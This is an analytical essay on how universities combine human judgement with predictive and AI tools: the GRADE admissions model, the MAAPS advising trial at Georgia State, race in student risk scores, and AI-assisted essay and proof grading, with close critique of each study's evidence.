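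GRADE estimated the chance that the committee would admit each applicant and converted it to a score on the reviewers' 0-to-5 scale. It also listed the parts of the file that a reviewer might find especially strong or weak. Reviewers could then quickly check the applicants who seemed certain to be admitted or rejected, and spend their time on the borderline cases. Compared with previous years, the number of full reviews per applicant fell by 71% and total reviewing time by at least 74%.

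The model was a logistic regression, which adds up the features of a file, each multiplied by a weight learned from past decisions, and turns the sum s into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)).

One of the features was how earlier applicants from the same college had fared. Waters and Miikkulainen estimated a college's admission rate as

(a + number admitted) / (a + b + number who applied),

where a and b supply a starting guess for colleges with few or no past applicants. Take a = 1 and b = 9, which are illustrative values and amount to a guess of 10%. A college with 12 admissions from 20 applicants then gets 13/30, or 43%, and one with none from 6 gets 1/16, or about 6%. (GRADE used the logarithm of the odds instead of the percentage, but the ordering is the same.) A new applicant from the college with six rejections starts at a disadvantage because of six strangers, who may simply have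 had weak grades.

The model did not use publications, awards, undergraduate subject or the recommenders' reputations, all of which were available to the reviewers. It also left out the statement of purpose, which had not improved the predictions. It did use the words in recommendation letters. According to Inside Higher Ed, "best" and "research" were associated with admission, while "good" and "programming" were associated with rejection.

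The department told reviewers which information was missing and asked them to pay particular attention to it. This was sensible advice, but the process made it hardest to follow for the applicants who most needed it. An applicant with ordinary grades and an excellent publication could get a low score, and therefore a quick check instead of a full review. Some files had only one human reviewer, but every file had at least one, so no applicant was rejected without a person looking at their file, as can happen with research grant bids.

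### The criticism and the withdrawal

GRADE attracted little public notice until late 2020, when its creators were due to speak to the physics department at the University of Maryland. Graduate students objected on Twitter that GRADE would further disadvantage groups already under-represented in computer science. At the talk, Steve Rolston, the department's chair, said that the model built in whatever bias the committee had in 2013. He later told Inside Higher Ed that having one person check each file was a poor safeguard, because knowing that an algorithm had advised against an applicant "will inevitably bias the way you look at it".

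"Inevitably" is too strong, because the choice between two scores made little difference to the officers in the 2022 experiment. But those officers were not told to review low-scoring applications quickly. The score at Texas was meant to shorten some reviews, so it could do harm even if no reviewer trusted it.

GRADE's creators answered that it was only meant to reproduce what the committee was already doing. They also said that race and gender both received a weight of zero when added to the model as features, which they took as evidence that the committee had been neutral. This is weak evidence, because the training method penalises large weights and tends to drop any feature whose information is already available from others. In the version that Waters and Miikkulainen describe, only 58 of 427 features had a nonzero weight. If the committee had undervalued graduates of women's colleges,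 for example, the model could have learned this from the colleges' admission records without giving gender any weight.

Comparing the scores of different groups would have been a better test, and the computer scientist Manish Raghavan told Inside Higher Ed he was surprised that nobody seemed to have done it. But a gap in scores could have come from prejudice or from real differences in preparation. To distinguish between them, the department would have had to give full reviews to a random sample of low-scoring applicants, with the scores hidden, and count how many the committee wanted to admit.

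The criticism may not have ended GRADE. In a statement reproduced by the AI Incident Database, the department announced on 1 December 2020 that it had phased the system out, and cited the potential to encode bias. But a university spokesperson told Inside Higher Ed that GRADE had become too difficult to maintain, and Texas Standard reports that it was last used in early 2020, months before the students complained.

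### A second look at rejected applicants

Burk-Rafel and colleagues (2021) used a similar prediction to give some applicants more attention at a large internal medicine residency programme, where American medical graduates train after their degree. They trained their model on 8,243 applications from three years, of which staff had chosen 1,235 for interview. In the next cycle, the programme's directors used the model to reconsider applicants whom human reviewers had screened out, and invited 20 of them to interview, about 5% of the number invited in an average year.

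GRADE and the residency tool both predicted what staff would decide, but staff used the predictions differently. At Texas, staff saw the score before the full review and could skip that review if the score was low. In the residency programme, the directors used the tool to find rejected applicants with high scores and looked at their files again, so they reviewed more files than they would have without it. A good applicant whom GRADE wrongly scored low might never get a careful reading, whereas a wrongly high score from the residency tool wasted only a few minutes of the directors' time.

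The second look adds work, so it does not solve the problem of volume that led Texas and Virginia Tech to use AI. The tool finds rejected applicants who resemble those the programme usually invites, so it is good at catching one tired reviewer's lapse but cannot correct a preference that all the reviewers share. An applicant's medical school was an important predictor in the model, so someone from a school the programme had always passed over would tend to get a low score and stay rejected.

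The 20 invitations show that the directors found applicants they wanted to meet, but not that these applicants were better than those the directors would otherwise have interviewed. The directors also knew that the tool favoured these applicants. A fairer test would mix high-scoring rejected files with other rejected files, hide the scores, and record which ones the directors chose.

Gecker describes how Stony Brook University in New York is testing AI summaries of applicants' essays and recommendation letters. The summaries draw attention to evidence such as a year of illness or the loss of a parent, so that an officer reads the grades from that time differently. This helps an officer who would have skimmed the letter, but one who would have read it in full may now read only the summary and miss whatever the AI left out.

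## Risk alerts and student advisers at Georgia State University

At Georgia State University, a large public university in Atlanta, software alerts advisers when a student seems likely to struggle. The adviser first has to find out what is wrong. The adviser also chooses the response, and can suggest tutoring, change the student's timetable, ask about money or do nothing. In a randomised trial, intensive advising with such alerts raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points at Georgia State, but produced no significant gain at any of the ten other universities that tried it.

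### The MAAPS programme

The programme is called Monitoring Advising Analytics to Promote Success, or MAAPS. Rossman, Kurzweil and Lewis (2023) evaluated it for the research organisation Ithaka S+R in *MAAPS Advising Experiment*. In autumn 2016, eleven large American public universities enrolled more than 10,000 new students in the trial, all from low-income families or the first generation in their family to go to college. Ithaka S+R randomly assigned about half of each university's participants to the programme, and the rest got the usual advising.

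Most MAAPS advisers began with 150 students or fewer. They regularly reviewed each student's plan of which courses to take and when, and watched for alerts. If a plan or an alert showed a problem, they contacted the student without waiting to be asked. Over the first four years at Georgia State, the average student in the programme prompted less than one contact with the adviser, while other triggers prompted more than 20.

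Georgia State's alerts use historical data to identify students who appear to be going off course. Advisers, but not students, could also see a risk prediction in Navigate, a program from the company EAB. The university assigned the treated students to specially trained MAAPS advisers. There were three of these advisers at a time and five over the whole study. The university had already cut its usual caseload from 700 students per adviser to 300, and the MAAPS advisers had about half that.

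### Results at eleven universities

Schechtman and colleagues compared 520 treated students with 517 control students at Georgia State. After four years, the treated students' grade point average was 0.16 higher on a 4-point scale, and they had earned 6 more credits, or roughly two courses. Ithaka S+R's *Monitoring Advising Analytics to Promote Success (MAAPS)* reports that the lead in grade point average was already 0.17 points after the first year.

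After six years, 68% of treated students had graduated, compared with 61% of the control group. Rossman and colleagues compared 488 treated and 476 control students, excluding those who were ineligible, never enrolled, opted out or died. The difference amounts to about 34 extra graduates and, allowing for the margin of error, could be anywhere from roughly 1 to 13 percentage points.

Across all eleven universities, 70% of students graduated in both the treatment and control groups. First-generation students were 2 percentage points less likely to have graduated or still be enrolled after six years if they were in the programme, but a follow-up test suggested that this could be chance. Apart from Georgia State, only the University of California, Riverside had a significant result of its own, and it was negative. Treated students there were 5 percentage points less likely to have graduated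 or still be enrolled, mainly because only 20 of them were still studying in the final term, compared with 38 in the control group. Rossman and colleagues could not explain this result, and it may well be chance, since they used a lenient 10% threshold for significance.

Georgia State's result could also be due to chance, though this is less likely. If the programme had no effect anywhere, there would still be an 18% probability (1 − 0.982¹¹) that at least one of the eleven universities would show a graduation difference as extreme as Georgia State's (p = 0.018). But there was reason to expect an effect at Georgia State in particular, since it led the project and had advised students in a similar way for years.

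Rossman and colleagues offer several explanations for the failure at the other universities. Georgia State made the MAAPS adviser the student's only adviser, but at eight universities students also kept an adviser in their department, and some preferred that person or did not understand the MAAPS adviser's role. A few universities had no working alert system for the first half of the programme, and others made advisers search the data themselves. Six lost advisers or other staff within two years, which increased caseloads. At four, between a third and a half of treated students had not met their MAAPS adviser in person after two years. Ten universities stopped after three years. Georgia State continued for longer, but the evaluation gives two end dates, 2020 and 2022.

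These explanations are plausible, but the eleven universities differ in too many ways to tell which explanation matters. One other university also made the MAAPS adviser the only adviser and saw no significant benefit, but it was short of an adviser and got its alert system late. The amount of contact does not seem to explain Georgia State's result, since its MAAPS advisers contacted students no more often than those elsewhere. Rossman and colleagues point instead to the quality of its alerts and of the support available to students.

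Almost all of Georgia State's gain came from Black students, whose graduation rate was 70% with the programme and 55% without it. Among other students, the rates were 69% and 68%. Black students had slightly more contact with their advisers, with 47 logged actions each over four years, compared with 42 for other treated students. This may be part of the reason, but the difference seems too small to explain why one group gained 15 points and the other gained 1.

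The trial cannot show how much the alerts contributed, because MAAPS combined them with lighter caseloads, special training and degree-plan reviews, and no group of students got one part without the others. At Georgia State, the control group's advisers also used data to decide whom to contact, though less intensively. The 7 points therefore measure what more intensive advising added at a university that already had alerts. A university that bought the software but left each adviser with 700 students would have no reason to expect the same result.

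### What makes an adviser's action expert

Schechtman and colleagues studied the advisers' side of this bundle, asking whether advisers used contextual information to choose their actions. Such information helps only if the adviser uses it well. The data cover 5,269 meetings between advisers and treated students. For each meeting, the adviser could tick any of 20 kinds of action, and for 1,888 meetings the adviser also wrote a comment. Two of the five researchers worked at the Georgia State institute that ran the trial.

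One student told an adviser that a medical condition made it impossible to walk long distances. The adviser put together a timetable that suited the student's interests and kept classrooms close together, and the student got high grades that term. The high grades don't prove that the adviser's expertise helped, because the student might have done just as well with any timetable. Schechtman and colleagues call an action expertly targeted only if it meets three conditions.

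| Condition | What it requires here | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | The compact timetable improves this student's chance of good grades | The student would have done as well or better without it |
| Targeted | The adviser is more likely to offer it because of the medical condition | The adviser offers it to everyone, or software chooses who gets it |
| Heterogeneous | It helps this student more than it would help a similar student who can walk normally | Everyone benefits equally, so choosing the right student adds nothing |

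To write this formally, let A be 1 if the adviser offers the compact timetable, U be 1 if the student has the medical condition, X be the student's administrative record, and Y be 1 if the student gets good grades. The benefit of the timetable to a student with a given value of U is

B(U) = P(Y = 1 | do(A = 1), X, U) − P(Y = 1 | do(A = 0), X, U).

"Do" means that somebody sets A to that value, as in an experiment, rather than observing students who happen to have it. The action is effective if B(1) is greater than 0 and heterogeneous if B(1) is greater than B(0). It is targeted if P(A = 1 | do(U = 1), X) is greater than P(A = 1 | do(U = 0), X).

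For example, the compact timetable might raise the chance of good grades from 40% to 70% for a student with the condition, a gain of 30 percentage points, and from 65% to 70% for a similar student without it, a gain of 5. An adviser who offers the timetable mainly to students with the condition meets all three requirements.

Whether an action counts as targeted also depends on how specifically one describes it. If every student gets a recommended timetable, "recommending a timetable" is not targeted, even if the adviser tailors each one to the student.

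### Why records cannot prove expertise

A university's data show what advisers did and how students fared, but not what students told their advisers. Schechtman and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, such data can never show that advisers target their actions expertly, because an expert adviser and one who acts at random can leave identical records.

Their proof constructs a pair of such cases. In one example, two universities each have 800 students with identical administrative records. At the first, 400 students have a hidden medical condition. The adviser offers all 400 a compact timetable, and they all do well. The adviser also offers it to 200 of the other students, picked at random, and 100 of those do well. At the second university, there is no hidden condition. The adviser offers the timetable to 600 students at random, and 500 of them do well. At both universities,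 nobody does well without the timetable.

In both universities' data, 500 of the 600 students with the timetable did well, and none of the 200 without it did. Only the adviser at the university with the hidden medical condition was targeting anything. The adviser's notes about the condition would help tell the two universities apart, but more data of the same kind would not.

### What the statistical test can show

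Schechtman and colleagues therefore tested for something weaker, called conditional dependence. An adviser's action and a student's outcome are conditionally dependent if knowing the action helps predict the outcome even after taking the student's record into account. Expertly targeted action always produces this dependence unless two effects cancel exactly. Other things produce it too, so passing the test is necessary for expertise but does not prove it.

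The test, adapted from work by Alur and colleagues on medical triage, pairs students whose records at entry were nearly the same. For example, two students might have similar school grades, test scores and family finances, but one got a warning about slow progress and finished the term with a grade point average below 3.5, while the other got no warning and finished above it. For each pair, a computer decides at random, with even odds, whether to swap which student is recorded as having got the warning. It repeats this process to make 1,000 shuffled copies of the data. If warnings had nothing to do with grades beyond what the records already show, the real data should look like any other copy. If warnings go with low grades more closely in the real data than in almost all the copies, they carry information about grades that is not in the records.

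If J of the 1,000 copies fit better than the real data, the p-value is (J + 1) / 1,001, so 3 such copies would give a p-value of 0.004. The researchers used the 424 students with complete records to test every kind of action for links to good and bad outcomes. Five kinds of action had statistically significant links after correction for the number of tests.

| Action | Times counted | Outcome it went with | Notes giving a reason |
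|---|---|---|---|
| Review the degree plan | 1,810 | Average of 3.5 or more that term | 6 |
| Recommend a timetable | 1,601 | Enrolling again next term | 243 |
| Ask the student to make an appointment | 1,035 | Average below 3.5 that term | 157 |
| Warn about progress towards the degree | 666 | Average below 3.5 that term | 27 |
| Correct the timetable | 503 | Average below 3.5 that term | 36 |

These five kinds of action account for 5,615 of the 8,385 actions in the test data, or 67%, which is where Schechtman and colleagues get their estimate that two in three actions were "plausibly" expertly targeted. They counted every use of any kind of action that passed the test, including uses that may have been purely routine, and did not assess each action individually.

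The two most common actions make up most of the total and are the weakest evidence of expertise. Advisers recommended a timetable to most students by default, and MAAPS required regular degree-plan reviews. Without these two, the share falls to 26%. The timetable result is also fragile. Leaving out the students of one adviser, who kept poor logs, raises its p-value from 0.04 to 0.16 in Schechtman and colleagues' own table, although they report that this does not change their findings.

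Another problem is that the test's record of each student includes only information from when the student entered the university, such as school grades and test scores, and leaves out the grades and credits earned afterwards. A real alert system can use those later grades. Suppose a student does badly in the autumn, an alert in January prompts the adviser to warn the student, and the student's spring grades are poor too. Adding the warning to the entry record would then improve the prediction of the spring grades, so the test would count the warning as evidence of the adviser's expertise, even though the adviser only did what the alert prompted.

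The researchers also found no significant link between advisers' actions in a student's first year and graduation within four years. They think the gap is too long for a link to be detectable, which is reasonable, but the evidence of advisers' expertise still covers only grades and enrolment a few months ahead, not the graduation rate that made the programme famous.

### What the advisers wrote down

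The advisers' comments are better evidence of judgement than the test, because they sometimes record the reason for an action. One student felt uncomfortable in a maths course and wanted to take it in the summer. The adviser knew that the student had already managed two summer courses, and agreed to a withdrawal. Another student simply wanted a break from maths, and the adviser urged the student to take the course in the autumn because a delay would put the student behind. Both students wanted to put off maths, and a tool with only this information would probably have given them the same advice.

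Other comments mention a student with no permanent home, one who was at college mainly because a parent had pressured them, and one who planned to transfer and needed to know which credits would count elsewhere. Advisers also used conversations to fill gaps in the records, such as credits from other institutions that the university had not yet entered. A better database could supply some of this information. Information about a student's lack of motivation would be much harder to collect, and many students would not want the university to store it.

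The comments also help explain why the tests linked three of the five actions to worse grades. The advice may have done harm, or advisers may have given it to students who were already struggling. For requests to make an appointment, the second explanation seems more likely, because in 109 of the 157 notes that gave a reason, the student had missed an appointment, had not booked one or was unresponsive. It is sensible to target these students, but a booking system could detect most of these cases without expertise.

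The notes undermine the case that timetable recommendations reflected advisers' expertise. Whenever advisers gave a reason for recommending a timetable, it was that the student had asked. Students who ask about next term's courses usually intend to come back, which would explain the link with enrolment whatever the adviser recommended. Advisers recorded tailoring the timetable to the student in 81 cases, and Schechtman and colleagues believe the true number is much higher. But advisers gave a reason for reviewing a degree plan, their most common action, in only six notes.

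Advisers differed greatly in how often they wrote about the software. Schechtman and colleagues marked comments that mentioned a review of its benchmarks or warnings, and found 495 by one adviser, 4 by a second and 1 by a third. The first adviser wrote more comments overall, but not nearly enough to explain the gap. The second wrote much more often than the others about how students seemed to be feeling. The advisers may have worked differently or only taken notes differently. The first adviser was also the one with poor logs, who ticked only 10 of the 20 kinds of action even when the comments described others.

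Because the trial had so few advisers, some of the 7-point gain may be due to these particular people rather than the programme, and another university that bought the software would not have the same advisers. Schechtman and colleagues suggest that future trials assign students to advisers at random, which would help separate the advisers' effect from the programme's.

The study's largest gap is that the historical risk scores were unavailable. Without them, researchers cannot tell whether an adviser followed an alert, ignored it or had already called the student before it appeared, so the study has no equivalent of an override rate. Advisers did log what prompted each contact, including alerts, so researchers could still compare what advisers did after alerts with what they did after routine reviews. A university starting such a programme now should save each alert as the adviser saw it,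 because the alert cannot be reconstructed later if the model changes.

### A Dutch trial of the alert itself

A randomised experiment at a large Dutch university came closer to measuring the effect of giving advisers risk information. In *Early warning systems for more effective student counselling in higher education*, Plak and colleagues (2022) studied a system that showed student counsellors each student's risk. The system accurately predicted which first-year students were at risk, but counselling with its help neither reduced dropout nor improved academic performance.

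This can happen because identifying students at risk is only part of helping them. Suppose the system flags 60 students who would otherwise drop out, and talking to a counsellor keeps one in 20 of them enrolled. If the counsellors would have contacted none of them without the system, it prevents three dropouts. If they would have contacted 40 of them anyway because of failed exams, it prevents only one. In that case, the counsellors need better ways to help students more than they need more accurate predictions.

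Plak and colleagues draw a similar conclusion, and suggest giving counsellors feedback they can act on and recommended practices. This might well help a counsellor who sees a red flag and doesn't know what to do next. But counsellors have to ask what is wrong when an alert leaves the response open. If the screen recommends tutoring, they may skip that question and refer a student to a tutor when the problem is that the student cannot walk far between classes.

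*The impact of an academic counselling learning analytics tool* (2024) reports a positive impact from a different tool over three years of use, so the Dutch result does not mean that such systems never work. The contrast with Georgia State also does not prove that advisers' time makes the difference, because the two universities have different students and systems. But together the two trials give a university good reason to spend money on advisers as well as predictions.

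### Race in the risk score

While the MAAPS students were at university, many other institutions were using Navigate with models that used race. In March 2021 the news organisation The Markup reported on data from public universities where the software rated Black students as high risk at two to four times the rate of white students. Race was an input to the model at nearly all the universities it examined, and among the most influential inputs at several. According to The Markup's *Texas A&M Drops “Race” from Student Risk Algorithm Following Markup Investigation* (2021), more than 500 institutions used the software, and some administrators did not know their model included race.

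The score estimated how likely a student was to drop out if they stayed in their chosen subject. Advisers saw a label of high, moderate or low risk, and a feature called Major Explorer showed how the risk might fall if the student switched subjects. Universities rarely trained advisers to interpret the score or told them how the software calculated it. Experts told The Markup that this would probably lead advisers to steer Black students away from science and engineering.

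The Markup had data on scores but not on how advisers used them, so this remained a prediction. Rossman and colleagues looked for such steering at Georgia State, where the alerts do not use race, and found no sign of it. In 2020, 16% of the Black students in the study were studying science, technology, engineering or mathematics, the same share as among the other students. This is reassuring about Georgia State, but it is weak evidence about universities whose models did include race.

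Whether an inflated risk score harms a student depends on what the adviser does with it. An extra phone call takes ten minutes from a student who was never in danger and may provide some useful advice, but a conversation about an easier subject could lead the same student to give up a career in engineering. Major Explorer displayed the option of an easier subject next to the score. In an interview for IHEP's *How can colleges use predictive algorithms equitably?*, the education researcher Denisa Gándara warned against diverting students into subjects where the model predicts they are more likely to succeed. She added that staff who see a poor prediction may give up on the student, but could also try to prove the prediction wrong.

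After the report, Texas A&M University removed the scores from advisers' screens and asked EAB for models without race. The University of Houston changed nothing. EAB said that its clients disagreed about using demographic data and that it was reviewing the matter with them.

Removing race from a prediction model may achieve less than it seems to. Iris Palmer of the think tank New America told The Markup that a model can infer race from a combination of data such as postcode, high school and family income. Fleischman (2021) reported on an audit of a college prediction system that found no evidence that removing protected characteristics made predictions fairer or more accurate. Gándara, Anahideh and colleagues (2023) used national data to show that predictions of student success are less accurate for students from racial minorities, and that the usual technical corrections mostly fail to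 fix this. AERA's *Algorithms Used by Universities to Predict Student Success May Be Racially Biased* (2024), a summary of the published study, reports that the models underestimate how likely Black and Hispanic students are to succeed.

An adviser who knows this can correct for it, at least roughly, by treating a high score for a Black student as a reason to ask questions rather than as a forecast. Brookings' *Using AI to predict student success in higher education* points out that the models often lack information about family support and the atmosphere on campus, which may matter especially to these students and which an adviser can ask about.

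Universities are under growing pressure to use such systems. In *Turning student data into student success*, Alstad-Calkins (2026) writes that British policy now expects universities to identify at-risk students early, but argues that data will not ensure good support unless staff also have training and work together across departments. Palmer considered predictions useful only if advisers understood how the model works and which factors produced each student's score. EAB says it gives users of its current type of model a report on the model's accuracy and the variables it uses. Such a report would have shown administrators at Texas A&M that their model included race, but an adviser meeting a worried student also needs to know why that student's score is high.

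## Teaching assistants writing feedback with AI suggestions

FeedbackWriter, a tool for teaching assistants who comment on essays, does much more than the Georgia State alerts, which gave advisers a student's name and left them to decide what to do. For each marking criterion, it finds the relevant sentences, assesses whether the essay meets the criterion and drafts a comment. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) tested it in an introductory economics course at the University of Michigan. Students whose assistants used it wrote better revisions, as scored by an AI, but did no better on a test of the material.

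The course had 354 students in 11 sections, each with its own assistant. For each of two essay assignments, students submitted a first draft, received comments and submitted a final draft. The researchers randomly chose which assistants would use FeedbackWriter for the first assignment, while the rest worked on a matching screen without AI. The two groups swapped for the second assignment. Both groups had the same criteria and collection of comments from earlier semesters. Together they handled 1,366 drafts.

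### One criterion on the screen

One assignment asked students to analyse a policy, such as a tax on farm water, at a time when shoppers were turning to oat milk. One criterion required students to identify almond milk and oat milk as "substitutes in consumption". If a student writes only that they are "substitutes", FeedbackWriter, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, highlights the sentences where the student tries to make the point. A coloured checkbox shows whether the AI judges that the essay meets the criterion. The teaching assistant can reverse this judgement with a click, which also switches the AI's comment between praise and criticism.

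The teaching assistant sees two possible comments side by side. One comes from an AI that is instructed to give hints without revealing the answer. This comment is specific to the essay and might ask how consumers choose between almond milk and the alternatives. The other is an instructor's comment on the same criterion from an earlier semester. The score box and the box for the comment that the student will see both start empty. The teaching assistant fills the comment box by inserting one of the two comments or writing something else.

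The checkbox, however, is already filled in with the AI's judgement. If the assistant does nothing, the student gets no AI comment, but the judgement stands. All the assistants interviewed said they used these judgements to set scores, so the design does less to keep unreviewed AI output out of marks than out of comments.

### Better revisions, as scored by an AI

Average essay scores rose from 47% on the first draft to 69% on the final draft with FeedbackWriter, and from 50% to 67% without it. After adjusting for first-draft scores and for differences among students and among assistants, Lu and colleagues estimated a benefit of 5 percentage points, or about two more of the 35 criteria.

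They give the effect size as d = 0.50 (the difference divided by the standard deviation) and compare it to moving a student from the 50th percentile to the 70th. This seems generous. Final scores had a standard deviation of 17 points, so a 5-point difference is about 0.3 standard deviations, which would move a student from the 50th percentile to a little above the 60th. The larger figure presumably divides by the smaller standard deviation that remains after the statistical adjustments.

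A more serious problem is that GPT-4o scored the drafts, using the same process that produced the suggestions. Lu and colleagues chose this because scores varied a lot between assistants and the assistants' first-draft scores were provisional. They also argue that an AI's known preference for its own writing should matter little here, because students wrote the essays. But GPT-4o's scores can still favour the FeedbackWriter group, because the feedback helped that group meet a standard GPT-4o had set.

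Suppose a student explains in plain words that shoppers buy oat milk instead of almond milk, and the AI wrongly marks the criterion as missing. A teaching assistant with FeedbackWriter passes on the AI's comment, the student adds the textbook phrase, and the score goes up, although a human reader would see no real improvement. A teaching assistant without FeedbackWriter sees nothing wrong, so the student changes nothing and the AI still marks the criterion as missing.

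An economics expert checked the AI's scoring by judging 60 essays on all 35 criteria, which took more than 13 hours. The AI agreed with the expert on 84.6% of the 2,100 judgements, so they differed on about five criteria per essay. FeedbackWriter's benefit is only about two criteria per essay, so the shared standard could explain much of it. Some of the gain is probably real, since students got more comments on things they had left out. Measuring how much would require someone to mark final drafts from both groups without knowing which group each draft came from.

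After handing in their final drafts, students could take a test, which people marked without knowing which kind of feedback each student had received. Students averaged 59% with FeedbackWriter and 56% without, but after adjustment for the quality of the final draft, the difference was slightly negative and not significant. This adjustment could hide a benefit that came through better drafts, but by the study's estimates that benefit would be less than half a point. Lu and colleagues suggest that revising one essay gives students too little practice with each idea. That may be right, but the result is also consistent with the tool helping students meet the criteria without improving their understanding of the economics.

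### More comments in the same time

Assistants using FeedbackWriter gave more comments per first draft, up from 6.6 to 10.5 on the first assignment and from 7.5 to 15.1 on the second, and marking took about as long as before. But the share of criteria that their comments covered rose only from 16.5% to 19.5%, or about one more criterion per essay. Part of the increase in comments was praise. On the second assignment, assistants inserted 3.7 of the AI's positive comments per first draft, and one assistant said these took hardly any extra time.

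The extra criterion could still matter to the student. Assistants said the AI caught mistakes they had overlooked, and several who had worked without it realised when they saw the final draft that they had missed errors in the first draft. The assistants also knew how to write better feedback than they had time to write. Asking a question that helps a student without giving away the answer takes time, and the AI's draft gave them a starting point.

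The teaching assistants inserted 3,141 comments from the AI and 1,348 from earlier semesters, and edited 806 (18%) of the total. Many edits added something the AI had left out. When a student wrote only "substitutes", one assistant kept the AI's question and added "What kind of substitutes are they?" The AI's question alone might have left the student thinking that the essay already answered it. Assistants also told students which passage to revise, and shortened comments by cutting explanations and writing "MB" for marginal benefit.

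Teaching assistants sometimes replaced several AI comments with one. A student who confuses demand with quantity demanded can fail several criteria for the same reason, and FeedbackWriter drafts a separate comment for each. An assistant who sees the common cause can explain the distinction once. This is the trial's clearest evidence of judgement, because the assistant had to read the essay as a whole, while the tool assessed it one criterion at a time. Assistants also used the instructor's old comment instead of the AI's when they wanted wording they knew the instructor had approved, or when a general remark would make the student check the whole essay.

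### Approvals and corrections

Lu and colleagues report that teaching assistants approved 88.7% of the AI's judgements and corrected 11.3%. An article on the trial, the University of Michigan's *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can’t replace them* (2026), presents the corrections as a sign of how important human oversight is. The corrections show that assistants did not accept every judgement. But a judgement counted as approved if nobody reversed it, whether the assistant checked it carefully or never looked at it.

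The expert disagreed with 15.4% of the AI's judgements. Even if every correction the assistants made was right, they kept some judgements the expert would have reversed, about 4% of the total or more than one per essay. These may not all be errors, since the expert was one person and some criteria were vague. The trial also planted no mistakes, unlike a later experiment in which teachers saw deliberately wrong marks, so nobody knows how many errors the assistants could have caught.

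Assistants reversed the AI 4.7 times per first draft on the first assignment and 0.7 times on the second. Lu and colleagues attribute the drop to clearer criteria, which they had refined with the instructors. This is plausible, but the groups had swapped, so different assistants were using FeedbackWriter the second time. They may have been less inclined to reverse the AI, or less careful. Reporting the results of the expert's check separately for each assignment would help distinguish these explanations, since half of the 60 essays came from each assignment.

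In interviews, the assistants said they formed their own judgement first and then checked the AI's. The software recorded each click and its time, but not what the assistants thought before they saw the checkbox, which researchers would need to know to calculate the weight of advice. The assistants also used the highlights to find the evidence, and moved a highlight only 11 times in 703 drafts. Even an assistant who ignored the checkbox might therefore have been judging sentences that the AI had picked out.

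One assistant's remark suggests that they sometimes saw the AI's judgement before forming their own. This assistant preferred a strict AI because, if it wrongly approved something, "I might skip over something", which couldn't happen if they had already judged the criterion themselves. The other assistants similarly found it easy to correct the AI when it wrongly called a criterion missing but harder to notice when it wrongly called one met. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend making the AI stricter. This should help as long as assistants keep correcting its false alarms, but if they tire of doing so, students will get criticism they don't deserve.

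### Scores that became more alike

Scores also varied less between assistants when they used FeedbackWriter. Greater consistency would be welcome in this course, because a student's mark should not depend on which assistant teaches the section. Before the trial, Lu and colleagues had watched five assistants at work and found that one accepted any named solution as "thoughtful and well-reasoned", while another wanted a full explanation of why it would work.

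But scores can also become more alike because the assistants all move towards the AI's suggestions. Suppose three essays each deserve 70. Without the tool, three assistants give them 62, 70 and 78. With it, they give 64, 65 and 66. The second set is much more consistent, but its marks are about as far from 70 on average, and all three students get less than they deserve.

The risk is real because the assistants described the AI as stricter than they were. They also said that disagreeing with it made them reread the criteria and sometimes ask the instructor what was meant, which is a good way to become consistent. The trial cannot show how much each contributed to the change, because the assistants marked different sections and most essays have no expert mark. A university could test this by having several assistants mark the same essays with and without the tool and comparing their marks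 with an agreed one.

### Grading proofs and commenting on them

The economics essays had detailed criteria that the instructors had rewritten for the AI, but courses where students write mathematical proofs rely much more on unwritten conventions. *When LLMs Help* (Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) used 30 students' answers to a hard five-part question from such a course, with each part building on the last. A graduate assistant, an undergraduate assistant and an AI system built on OpenAI's o3-mini each graded every answer by choosing from fixed categories, such as "fully correct" or "minor issues". The figures below show how often two graders chose the same category.

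| What they graded | Graduate and undergraduate | Graduate and AI | Undergraduate and AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution, all five parts | 87% | 67% | 63% |
| Solution, last part only | 93% | 33% | 33% |
| Writing, all five parts | 95% | 82% | 79% |

The two assistants often disagreed because one had missed an error. When the AI disagreed with them, it had often found a real mistake but graded it more harshly. It also took off marks for steps that the course let students skip, and sometimes for using a different method from the instructor's, although its instructions allowed other methods. Unlike the AI, the assistants knew what the class had agreed to take for granted. This mattered most in the last part, where a grader has to decide how much an earlier mistake should count.

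The 33% figure is weak evidence about current models because *When LLMs Help* used a model that the course had chosen in spring 2025. *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (2026) found that, on 65 homework answers, the best AI graders agreed with a consensus human mark at least as well as two human graders agreed with each other. Better models will make fewer mathematical errors, but somebody will still have to tell them when a lecturer accepts a skipped step.

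The AI did better at writing comments. Thirteen former assistants ranked anonymous comments from the three graders, along with the option of writing their own. Where both human graders had commented, the AI's comment came first in 28 of 81 rankings, the graduate's in 25 and the undergraduate's in 15, but the AI's also came last in 23. Where neither had commented, often because little was wrong, the assistants preferred writing their own comment to using the AI's by 60 to 52. Many found the AI's comments too wordy. The assistants valued the AI's thoroughness most when the work had major errors. The study did not test whether students learned more from the comments.

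Strictness that makes a grade less accurate can therefore still make feedback more useful. A student whose proof has a serious gap may benefit from a list of everything that needs justifying, even if the student should not lose marks for some of the items. Mahinpei and colleagues conclude that software should treat grading and feedback as separate tasks.

### Marking first, then seeing the AI

*AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (Mahinpei, Dean and colleagues, 2026) reports a follow-up field experiment in a machine learning course with 11 teaching assistants and 88 participating students. Written comments were optional. For a random half of the answers, an AI-drafted comment appeared, but only after the assistant had graded the answer and clicked "Done Grading".

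The AI drafts raised the share of answers that received a comment from 21.7% to 32.5%. Experts compared 105 pairs of comments without knowing which had been written with AI help. They preferred the AI-assisted comment in 65 pairs, mostly because it was more specific, and the other comment in 4. Assistants spent about ten seconds more per answer at this stage when they had the drafts, partly because they were writing comments they would otherwise have skipped.

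The assistants chose a grade before they saw the AI's draft, so the researchers could ask whether the draft changed their minds. In 3.9% of cases, the assistants said that, after reading it, they would have given a lower grade. Nobody checked whether the lower grades would have been right, but several assistants described going back and finding an error they had missed.

The order also affects whose judgement stands when assistants get tired. The share of comments that used the AI's draft fell from 60% on the first homework to 34% on the last, and one assistant stopped reading the drafts towards the end of term. An assistant who stops reading the AI's output in this system leaves their own grade in place, whereas one who stops checking it in FeedbackWriter leaves the AI's judgement.

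*First Impressions* (2026) found that AI summaries of product reviews swayed shoppers' ratings more when shown before the reviews than after them. Marking is a different task, but the finding is another reason for a university to hide the AI's judgement until the assistant has recorded their own.

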